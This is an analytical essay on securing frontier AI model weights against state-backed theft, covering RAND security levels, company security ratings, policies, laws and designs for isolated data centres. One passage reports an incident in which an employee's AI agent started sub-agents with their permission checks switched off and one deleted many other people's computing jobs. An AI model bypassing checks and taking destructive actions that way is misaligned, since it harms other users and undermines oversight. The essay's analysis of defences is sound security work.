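Lack of effort probably explains part of the absence of reported thefts, at least in the early years. Few governments would have made a language model a top target before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, foreign developers have been able to get some of the same abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on another model's outputs. A state that can wait a few months for a good open-weight model also has less reason to risk a spy.

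This explanation gets weaker as models improve. Gekker and colleagues say that states are already trying to obtain American AI technology by recruiting insiders and applying for remote jobs under false identities. The researchers don't say how many of these attempts target model weights, and an agent hired to write ordinary software may never have access to them. But a state that does this is clearly making some effort.

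Good defence is the least plausible main explanation for the lack of a publicly known state theft of model weights, because in 2024 frontier developers had not finished putting RAND's most urgent measures in place. The size of the weights may have protected them better than any deliberate measure the companies took. The public record is as consistent with Ladish's guess that states had already stolen something crucial as with the guess that they haven't.

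### Which operations become public

Counting known break-ins would greatly exaggerate how often states succeed. If 20 of 100 operations against well-defended targets succeeded, and the public learned of half the successes but only two of the failures, newspapers would report ten successes and two failures. A reader would conclude that attackers succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

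A few failed attacks have become public. In 2011 attackers used the secrets stolen from RSA against Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. Lockheed said it noticed the attack almost at once and lost no customer, programme or employee data. During the Salt Typhoon campaign, T-Mobile reported that intruders had come in through another company's network, and that it cut the connection before they reached sensitive customer information. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which wanted to reassure their customers, but they are plausible. They suggest that fast detection can stop a state attacker that has already got past the first barrier.

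The record is also biased the other way, because it leaves out operations that nobody ever discovered, and the best ones are the most likely to be missing. The Triangulation attackers nearly avoided discovery, and their operation might have gone on for years more if their targets had not included people who study network traffic for a living.

The attackers took emails, call records and design documents, which are small compared with an AI model. If the 60,000 State Department emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they came to 6 gigabytes, or 0.3 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. Even compressed 16-fold, that model would be about 20 times as large as the emails. The Microsoft case doesn't show whether the attackers could have taken that much data unnoticed, because they didn't need to.

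However, intruders have stolen large amounts of data over networks. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders, apparently from China, had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter jet from contractors' computers. Internet connections have become much faster since then. Size protects data only if someone limits or monitors outgoing data, and the contractors evidently did neither well enough.

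### Connected and isolated systems compared

The F-35 case also comes closest to a direct comparison between connected and isolated computers. The intruders took data from connected computers, but according to the *Journal*'s sources, they could not reach the most sensitive material, which the contractors kept on computers with no internet connection. Those computers probably also had stricter security and fewer users, so isolation may not be the only reason the intruders failed to reach them. Lockheed, the main contractor, said it knew of no breach of classified information, which is consistent with the newspaper's account.

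The other cases support the same conclusion, though less clearly. All five attacks on connected companies came in over a network, and as far as is known, none required bribing an employee or entering a building. Of the six losses from isolated or classified systems, two needed a drive that someone carried in, three came from people who already had access, and one remains unexplained. None is known to have started with an outsider crossing an air gap from the internet. We would expect this difference from the analysis of a connected model's extra entry points.

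Known break-ins can't be used to work out how often attacks on isolated networks succeed, because nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many such networks states have tried to enter or how many attempts failed. States may also attack isolated systems less often because they expect it to be hard, which would make those systems look safer than they are against a determined state. The organisations most likely to isolate their networks also tend to be the most secretive. Microsoft and Google disclosed their break-ins, but a defence ministry that lost something from a classified network would usually keep quiet.

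The largest losses also came from isolated systems. Martin and Schulte could take so much because their agencies trusted them and didn't check what they were taking out. An AI company that moved its weights to an isolated network but let dozens of engineers copy them freely would be open to the same kind of theft. Ding needed only that freedom to copy files at Google, and the network's connection to the internet made no difference to his theft.

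None of these cases directly tests RAND's claim, because none involves a known OC5 attack on a connected system with protection at or near SL5. Microsoft's login system and the American telephone networks fell far short of SL5. Where a top state did use its best tools, the targets were ordinary phones or a plant in Iran whose operators had no idea that such an attack was possible. The failures of Microsoft and the telephone companies support RAND's view that normal industry practice is not enough, but they don't show whether a purpose-built defence would fail too.

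## How well the leading AI companies are protected now

No leading AI company appears to have the best possible defences, so if a top state stole a connected model tomorrow, the theft would reveal little about them. The most direct evidence is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 about unpublished security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' summary in Daily Sabah, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, and Reuters could not verify the report. The public doesn't know who made the assessments or which of the companies' systems they covered.

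Two former US officials spoke to the newspaper on the record. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, who served on the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said they could do a lot more "and should frankly be required to".

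Companies rated "just below SL3" can differ in how well they are protected. RAND's detailed version of SL3 has 262 controls, and a company with 250 of them in place would be just below the level. A thief would gain little if the missing 12 concerned record-keeping and staff training, but if they included the limit on who may copy the weights, the other 250 might not help much. Even a company with several SL4 measures would rate below SL3 until it had all the SL3 controls.

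RAND designed SL3 to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so a company just below it may be vulnerable to some of them. A standard operation by a leading state-sponsored group is one grade above what SL3 is meant to stop, and an OC5 operation is two grades above. Some coverage made the rating sound better than it is. Proto Thema took it to mean that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states.

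Progress seems to have been slow. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies stood between SL2 and SL3. If that guess and the new ratings are both about right, the two leading companies have moved up by less than one level in almost three years. They also had far more to protect at the end of that period than at the start.

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. According to Proto Thema, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry have to cooperate.

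### What Anthropic has disclosed about itself

Anthropic's protections for its model weights are aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, not at sophisticated insiders or states that string together new zero-days. Anthropic wrote in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed against those attackers. Both points are from the report's appendix on weights, as described by a security blogger in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

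Anthropic's statement that its own defences fall short is more convincing than its statement that its competitors' do. Few companies would volunteer that about themselves, and the ratings reported in December are consistent with it. It's less clear how Anthropic could know its competitors' defences, and a company that falls short has some interest in saying that everyone does.

The appendix lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, hardware security keys, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and central monitoring. Several match what RAND recommended in 2024. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six controls and did not reveal which. That is sensible, since a list of gaps would help an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether, for example, the cap on outgoing data covers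 every cluster that holds weights.

Anthropic also expects protecting its models to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of which have weaker security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, which gives attackers better tools. And the company keeps tightening checks on customers and measures against distillation, which makes it harder to copy a model through its answers, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

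If Anthropic succeeds in shutting out distillers' fake accounts, the defences around the weights may therefore face stronger attacks than before.

One incident in the report shows how ordinary the weak points can be. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to several models. These included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities. The contractors could use it for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They never had access to the weights, but RAND would expect even attackers much weaker than a state to be capable of a breach like this.

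In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, so the company learned of the problem only from the missing jobs. It believes the deletion was an accident but has no record to confirm this. A spy using an agent in the same way would not have deleted anything, so there would have been no missing jobs to alert the company. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of the sensitive clusters.

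Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort that April. It explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had concluded its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using so many AI agents that older ways of controlling access no longer worked. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped developing most new product features, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

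Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Neither step needed new science or special hardware. Two years earlier, RAND had listed reducing the number of people with access among its most urgent recommendations. So at least part of the gap in early 2026 was work that Anthropic could do within months once it made the work a priority.

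### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard to its most capable models since May 2025. The standard covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover states that develop new attacks specifically for Anthropic, so it excludes OC5 and much of OC4.

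The other leading developers have published policies too. The table uses the versions named in it, and companies revise these documents often.

| Company and policy | Attackers or level of protection it has in view | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard | Criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state attacks | States that target the company with new methods; sophisticated insiders |
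| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous the model's abilities are | OC5 operations, even for the most dangerous models |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A list of security measures for models with "high" capability | Any grade of attacker that the measures should stop |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | States |
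| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Theft of high-risk models, as far as prevention is feasible and "commercially practicable" | Any grade of attacker |

None of these policies commits a company to stopping an OC5 operation. Google DeepMind's written policy goes furthest, recommending SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers. OpenAI's 2025 text had an unusual provision for models of "critical" capability. The company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for them, a standard the text left to be written later.

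Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, when the third version of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect. The July 2026 revision separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's roadmap for itself, and security that can withstand state attackers falls mostly under the industry recommendations. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers reach RAND's SL4 and protect weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

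Anthropic defended the division partly on grounds of feasibility. It wrote in its announcement that ASL-3 had proved workable. For stronger security, it cited RAND's statements that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Company policy is therefore poor evidence for RAND's claim, because it relies on that claim rather than on a failed attempt to build SL5.

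The other argument, about competition, is partly persuasive. Suppose three companies have equally capable frontier models, and a state has an independent 30 per cent chance of stealing each one. The chance that it gets at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If one company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 53 per cent, because the state can still steal from the other two. The company that acts alone also pays the full cost and slows itself down. If all three cut their risk to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 14 per cent.

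The argument is weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, since a thief can't get the same thing elsewhere. Some critics also think it excuses too much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version abandons Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* predicts that competition will keep pushing security aside, and notes that Anthropic cited this pressure as a reason for weakening its commitments.

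### The dispute over cloud providers

A separate criticism, made in an online dispute over the second version of the policy, is that Anthropic was probably in breach of it. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic serves its models from data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and other companies. The critic pointed out that some people at those companies could probably access the weights, and that several of the companies compete with Anthropic.

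An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope, as a May 2025 update made clear. In that update, Anthropic accepted responsibility for "basic" insider risk but not for sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

The critic answered that this left hundreds of people, many of them clearly working outside Anthropic, with both opportunity and motive. Calling them "sophisticated insiders" put them outside the policy's scope, which few readers would have guessed. The two sides also seem to have meant different things by "access". Permission to run a model on a machine is much less dangerous than permission to copy its weights to a new one without leaving a detailed record, and the critic thought it reasonable to count the second kind of access as a breach even when the person was authorised.

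The critic has the stronger argument about the wording, since an executive at a competing cloud company is hard to recognise as an "insider" at Anthropic. It is less clear how much danger the cloud companies themselves pose. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and either would risk its whole cloud business if customers learned that it had stolen from one of them. But a state doesn't need the company's cooperation if it can recruit one of those hundreds of people or break into one of their accounts. In its reply, Anthropic discussed whether the policy covered this, not whether it could happen. Once confidential computing is in general use, it is supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud company in this way.

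### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security, and it delayed training mainly to improve both. No safety or security incident prompted the decision, nor did any credible concern that one had occurred. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

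Anthropic is also moving staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already reassigned dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them will work on protecting weights.

The change most relevant to state attackers is Anthropic's use of highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, which Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic designed the clusters to make the weights and the underlying technology harder to steal, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It has not published how the clusters connect to other networks or what grade of attacker they are meant to stop.

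Restricted clusters probably protect unreleased models best. A model that only a few researchers use can stay in one closely guarded place, but once Anthropic sells access to it through several cloud companies, those companies' data centers must hold copies of the weights too. The clusters could therefore delay a theft until the model's release, which is useful if the model stays unreleased for months. They would do much less to protect the models that millions of customers use, which are the ones RAND's claim is about.

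Amodei called the delay very substantial. He estimated that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. As a rough calculation, suppose a theft by China would wipe out a 12-month lead. The delay is certain to use up six weeks of that lead, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 6 ÷ 52, or about 12 percentage points. With a six-month lead, the figure is about 23 points.

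This counts only the lead over China. The delay is worth more than that because a stolen model could be used to do harm and because better security also protects later models. But a domestic competitor gains the six weeks whether or not the security works. A company that thinks mainly about its position in the race could therefore reasonably decide to train the model before improving its security.

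Outsiders can't yet tell what the delay achieved, and Anthropic has not said which measures it wants in place by January. According to ynet, Anthropic's spokesperson cited the delay, the staff moves and the tighter restrictions in response to the *Financial Times*. The ratings reported a few days later may therefore predate some of the improvements.

### What the law requires

No law in force in late 2026 appears to require an AI company to stop the most capable state attackers.

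| Rule | Security duty | Attackers in view |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Adequate" protection for the most capable models and the machines they run on | Insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects; roughly OC3 and up |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties", with no grade |
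| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | No grade |
| US federal measures | Voluntary commitments | No grade |

The European rules are the most demanding. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed that chapter must state which attackers they mean to stop. A company that expects foreign states to try to steal its weights would seem to have to include them, but the code doesn't specify how capable a state it must withstand. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. A court might have to decide whether SL3 counts as "adequate" for a model that several intelligence services want.

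California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect weights, and to do what they describe. A company that promised only to keep out criminals, and did so, would apparently comply. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required protection appropriate to the risks from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's usual term for state hackers and similar attackers.

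The two systems also differ on what a company has to report. The European code requires a company to tell the authorities about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. California requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A company that discovered a spy service had copied its model and was using it quietly would not have to report the theft under California's rule.

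In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that set security conditions for storing the weights of advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Stealing weights is a crime under federal law, as Ding's conviction for taking Google's trade secrets suggests, but that law doesn't specify how their owners should guard them. In 2026, several leading companies, including Anthropic, signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

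Amodei now wants Congress to go further. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block a model if its protection was too weak for its abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports such assessments but doubts that a law could stop a company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic already wrote a compliance document for California's law that is separate from its own, fuller policy.

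A legal standard would also need someone able to test whether companies meet it, and Ladish's doubts about private testers apply to auditors too. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which only governments can provide.

### Why the companies have not gone further

Much of the gap between the leading companies' present security and SL5 clearly exists because they have preferred to spend their time and money on other things, even if nobody can build SL5. Nobody doubts that SL3 is achievable, and RAND has listed its controls, yet the leading companies have apparently not implemented all of them.

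Money doesn't seem to be the tightest limit, at least for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and Anthropic could probably pay for several years of serious work on it. Money is less help with delays to research. Rosen's list of what the companies still need includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which slow research down. The engineers who could build the defences are often the same people who train and serve the models, as Anthropic's transfers show.

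Those explanations fit SL3 and much of SL4 better than SL5. No company can buy a finished module that runs a frontier model without ever releasing its weights, and spending more this year would not produce one by next year. A developer that had made security its only priority since 2024 might well be at SL4 by now and still have no way to protect a public service against an OC5 operation.

In the debate over Anthropic's third policy, one reader asked how protection from state hackers could be out of reach when the US government uses Claude to process classified information. The reader suggested that servers trusted with government secrets should be safe enough to hold the weights too. Another replied that Chinese hackers had reportedly broken into top-secret American networks before, when there was probably less to gain. Neither point settles whether such protection is possible, but the government's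 use of Claude does show that a company will accept strict isolation for a customer who insists on it. Those servers have a small, known group of users, while the same company also sells a public service that anyone with a credit card can use.

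## Designs for protection against states, and what they give up

Most designs that aim to stop an OC5 operation start from RAND's 2024 list for SL5. Under that list, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connections, in rooms that armed guards watch at all times and where nobody works alone. Staff frequently inspect every device for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics, and they physically remove or disable cameras, speakers and wireless parts. The developer writes its own software or takes it from an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency, and chooses its hardware suppliers just as strictly. The system has eight independent layers of defence.

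The list puts security far above availability. For example, if staff lose the key to a copy of the weights, they lose that copy for good, because RAND allows no recovery system that a spy could abuse. A company could keep a second copy under another key, but that would give a thief a second target.

RAND's cap of 50 gigabytes a month on data leaving the isolated network also rules out a large public service. A text service with 100 million users who each receive 30 kilobytes a day would send out about 90 terabytes a month, which is 1,800 times the cap. Compressing the answers to 3 per cent of their original size would still leave the total at 54 times the cap.

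RAND therefore gave developers a second option, the sealed weight module. It expected companies to use them for every model in production, including those that only their own staff use. Staff would load the weights into a module inside the isolated network, and the module would then carry them out to the data centre. The list explains in detail how to protect an isolated model, but for a public model it relies on the sealed module, which RAND left to further research and Gekker and colleagues still list as something to develop.

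### The draft SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a draft standard, the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded a year earlier. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it, but it doesn't ask them to adopt SL5 now.

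About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators contributed to the technical work, and a separate group of senior security figures advised them. The draft thanks Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Their involvement makes the draft a better guide than RAND's list to what AI companies might accept, but doesn't commit any company to anything.

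The draft covers only work that must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. It adds its rules to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The Foundation for American Innovation had recommended the same approach in February, after finding that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. NIST published its own draft guideline on AI data centre security in July.

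The outer part of the design is an air-gapped network on which staff and AI systems do research. It may link several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train and run a model.

| Part of the design | Main rules | What the rules should stop |
|---|---|---|
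| Outer network | No connection to any outside network | Remote break-ins |
| Weight enclaves | Each in a single building, with a hardware cap on outgoing data | Removal of the weights, even by an intruder nobody has noticed |
| Software in the enclaves | Only tested and signed code, and no interactive programming | Hostile code and improvised copying |
| Rooms | Shielding against radio signals, filtered power, interlocking doors, no wireless devices | Eavesdropping, and intruders who follow staff inside |
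| Staff | Five grades of vetting, at least two authorised people in the room, two approvals for critical operations | Planted or bribed employees |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers | A flaw or backdoor in one product |

The strictest rules apply to physical access. Only people with the highest of the five grades may enter the shielded rooms without an escort, so even someone with the second-highest grade needs one, as does a supplier's repair technician.

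The cap on outgoing data should protect the weights even if the other defences fail. The draft doesn't set an exact cap, because that depends on the model's size and how long the company wants a theft to take. It suggests several ways for staff to work within a low cap. For example, they could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out of the enclave, or have the protected model send out only the plan of an experiment, which a less capable model in the outer network would carry out.

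### A standard for research, not for customers

Thiergart and colleagues name an AI company that is close to automating its own research as a primary user of the standard. They expect that by then a frontier model will be worth more to the company for internal research than for sales to customers. They cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and Amodei, who has said that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. At such a company, most of the people and programs that use the model are inside the isolated network, so few answers have to leave it.

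The draft has almost nothing about serving the public. NIST's catalogue includes a control for separating publicly accessible components from an organisation's internal network. The draft marks part of this control "not applicable" because the network it describes has no such components.

The draft relies largely on disconnecting the model, so it doesn't refute RAND's conclusion about connected models. A company could build everything in the draft by 2029, and keep every spy out, without showing that a public service can withstand an OC5 operation. Some parts, such as better-protected chips and the cap on outgoing data, could also make a public service safer, but the draft doesn't describe how to combine them in such a service.

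The task force knew about this problem from the start. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5 "or is it all just closed at that point". The draft answers that question only for users inside the company.

Even the isolated version may come too late for its intended use. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the taskforce, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that companies on their present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

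### What the draft leaves unsettled

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A company can check records and interview people who know a candidate, but it doesn't have the legal powers or secret files of an intelligence agency. In their draft, they also ask whether companies could monitor staff closely enough in California and Illinois, where the law restricts such monitoring, and how companies should screen people who aren't US citizens.

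Thiergart said in the talk that government vetting is a problem for the AI industry because American security clearances take too long and many of the industry's technical staff, perhaps including some in critical positions, are not US citizens. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that government agencies develop a faster process for AI companies. He says this may require changes to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear power as a precedent.

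The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its shielded rooms, but lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The security chief would be certifying the building under pressure to start a training run that can't begin until the building is ready.

The second big uncertainty is whether screening can catch hostile content in outside data. People review only what the automated tools flag, or a sample of it, so they never see the hostile documents that the tools miss. If a company brings in a billion documents and the tools flag one in 10,000, reviewers still have 100,000 to read. The cap on outgoing data doesn't restrict incoming data, but it would still slow the removal of weights if hostile text got through and took effect. So hostile data is probably more useful to a state that wants to sabotage a model than to one that wants to steal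 it.

The third concerns long-distance links. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any encryption can protect such a link from a top state, so their design bans direct network connections between enclaves. Staff who need to move more data than the cap allows must carry it on encrypted drives. The ban would make it very hard to train one model at several sites, because the chips that train a model together normally exchange updates many times an hour. The draft mentions training with updates carried between sites by courier once a day, but calls the idea speculative.

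The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 make it harder to trust the remaining links in the outer network. Using encryption devices from two suppliers protects against a mistake in one product, but not against a weakness in an algorithm that both use.

### Serving users from a locked building

Inference is easier to isolate than research, because a finished model only has to take in requests and return answers. RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure inference data centres therefore divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. The design uses mathematical proofs to check the rules by which the parts exchange messages. If requests and answers travel on separate one-way paths, engineers can build and check each path for a single job. An attacker with hostile code inside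 could still try to communicate through the two paths together, so checks on what passes through them remain essential.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation by Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026), gives a clearer idea of what users would lose. It describes how they designed an AI data centre to withstand state attackers. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the service could do without. The table compares their choices with ordinary commercial practice.

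| Design question | Comer and Young's choice | A typical online AI service |
|---|---|---|
| When is it available? | Intermittently, to users who can tolerate delays | At any hour, with answers in seconds |
| How does it change and connect? | Fixed software, no networking | Frequent updates, constant connection |
| What does it run on? | Custom equipment for one purpose | Mostly general-purpose servers |
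| What may enter the building? | Restricted physical inputs | Regular deliveries of parts and new machines |
| Who works there? | As few people as possible | Staff and contractors, day and night |

An intelligence analyst could use such a service to submit a batch of documents in the evening and read the results the next morning, but a programmer could not use it for an AI agent that needs to run code, read the error and retry every few seconds. Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside", which is discouraging for companies that hope to reach SL5 by gradually improving their present data centres.

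RAND's claim that developers can build such facilities today is based on engineering judgement rather than a test, since RAND also recommends that they begin detailed design and prototyping now. No results from a complete prototype appear to be public as of early December 2026. Researchers have tested separate parts, such as confidential computing and a small monitor that controls the chips, and found that they need not slow a service much, but nobody has reported what happens when a skilled team attacks a whole facility.

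*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for IAPS, proposes a small secure inference pilot to test whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. The White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would launch the pilot with industry. The memo asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but it sets no budget or timetable for the pilot.

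Nevo proposes a much larger national effort, led from the White House over two to three years, to improve hardware, software, staff security, facilities and security operations. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small facilities that run models but don't train them. These would be used to test individual SL5 measures, give staff practice and run sensitive government work. In an emergency, they could also house models that turned out to be dangerous only after training.

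Full-scale sites would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. These exercises would provide much better evidence than private testing because the agencies have some of the abilities that define an OC5 operation.

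Tens of billions of dollars is a lot for a security programme but not for the AI industry, which plans to invest hundreds of billions a year, according to IAPS. Nevo's figure also presumably includes the chips, power and buildings that any large AI site needs, so it doesn't isolate the cost of security. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Waiting would therefore make security harder and more expensive to add, since companies are already constructing the data centres of 2028.

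Another approach is to keep the strongest model in a protected building and let customers use a weaker one outside. Rinberg and colleagues suggest this, with a stricter cap on outgoing data for more capable models. In their most extreme test, the strong model helped the weak one with only ten yes-or-no answers per problem. At that rate, RAND's cap of 50 gigabytes a month would cover 40 billion problems, so the amount of data would no longer limit the service.

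This arrangement would make the answers worse. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, the weak model used the ten answers to solve only 8 per cent of the problems that it had failed but the strong model could solve. This rose to 13 per cent when the strong model also wrote the yes-or-no questions, to imitate a weak model that knew better what to ask. On a set of programming problems, the same change raised the figure from 38 to 52 per cent. People pay for the strongest model mainly because it solves problems that cheaper ones can't, and on the hardest of those problems this arrangement loses most of that benefit. More bits per answer would help, but would require a higher cap.

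### What isolation costs

Strict isolation slows research, including research that would make AI safer. Even at SL3, two levels below SL5, one of RAND's suggested options lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but take out only 1 gigabyte of results a month. Recording what happens inside a model with 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would produce 2 megabytes per token. The monthly allowance would therefore cover 500 tokens, or about a page of text.

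The researcher could analyse the data inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions. But the SL5 draft bans interactive programming there and requires all code to pass tests and be signed before it runs. A researcher who normally tries an idea, looks at the result and changes a line of code would have to wait for approval after each change.

One researcher expects strict security rules to hinder safety work more than capabilities work. Many of the most promising safety methods require broad access to the newest model, because people learn how it behaves by trying things out. Strict rules would also limit how much researchers can use that model as an assistant and how many colleagues they can discuss their work with. The researcher still considers these drawbacks small for a company developing something so dangerous.

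The delay depends on how much of the work needs the weights. If a fifth of a project needs them, and isolation makes that part take three times as long, the whole project takes 40 per cent longer (0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4). If half of it needs them, the project takes twice as long. Thiergart and colleagues try to keep that share small by allowing fast experiments in the outer network. AI systems there can run code that people have not fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined environment.

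They also try to avoid some practices of secret government programmes. In the talk, Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information usual in such programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that leading engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft therefore allows protected offices in cities. But a company that also wants to protect its research ideas can hardly avoid separating information among its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the central principle for keeping such ideas safe is to limit who knows a complete idea.

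Lost sales may be a bigger obstacle than slow research. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose isolating a model costs its developer $6 billion in sales and lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, the lower risk is worth $2 billion to the developer and $20 billion in total. The developer would sensibly refuse, even though isolation would be worth it overall unless customers lost more than $14 billion from not having the model.

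Nevo also points out that competition makes this worse. He doesn't think companies need to isolate their models now. His plan, like the task force's, is to prepare the tools so that the government can later require or pay for SL5 if AI becomes important enough to national security.

### Isolating only the most dangerous models

A company could give up much less by isolating only a few models. The SL5 draft's strictest rules protect "covered models", those above a capability threshold, and less risky models may run outside the enclaves. A company could go further and sell its ordinary models through the public cloud at SL3 or SL4 while keeping the most dangerous ones off the internet. Anthropic uses restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, which may be a step towards this division.

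One objection is that the most dangerous model is usually the strongest, which is also the one the company most wants to sell. A model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, for example, is valuable to every company that writes software. The draft also lets each company set its own threshold, and a company that would lose billions by isolating a model has a strong reason to set it high.

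However, companies don't always sell their best model right away. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and Rosen and Covino write that developers typically use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. A model could stay isolated during that time without costing the company any planned sales.

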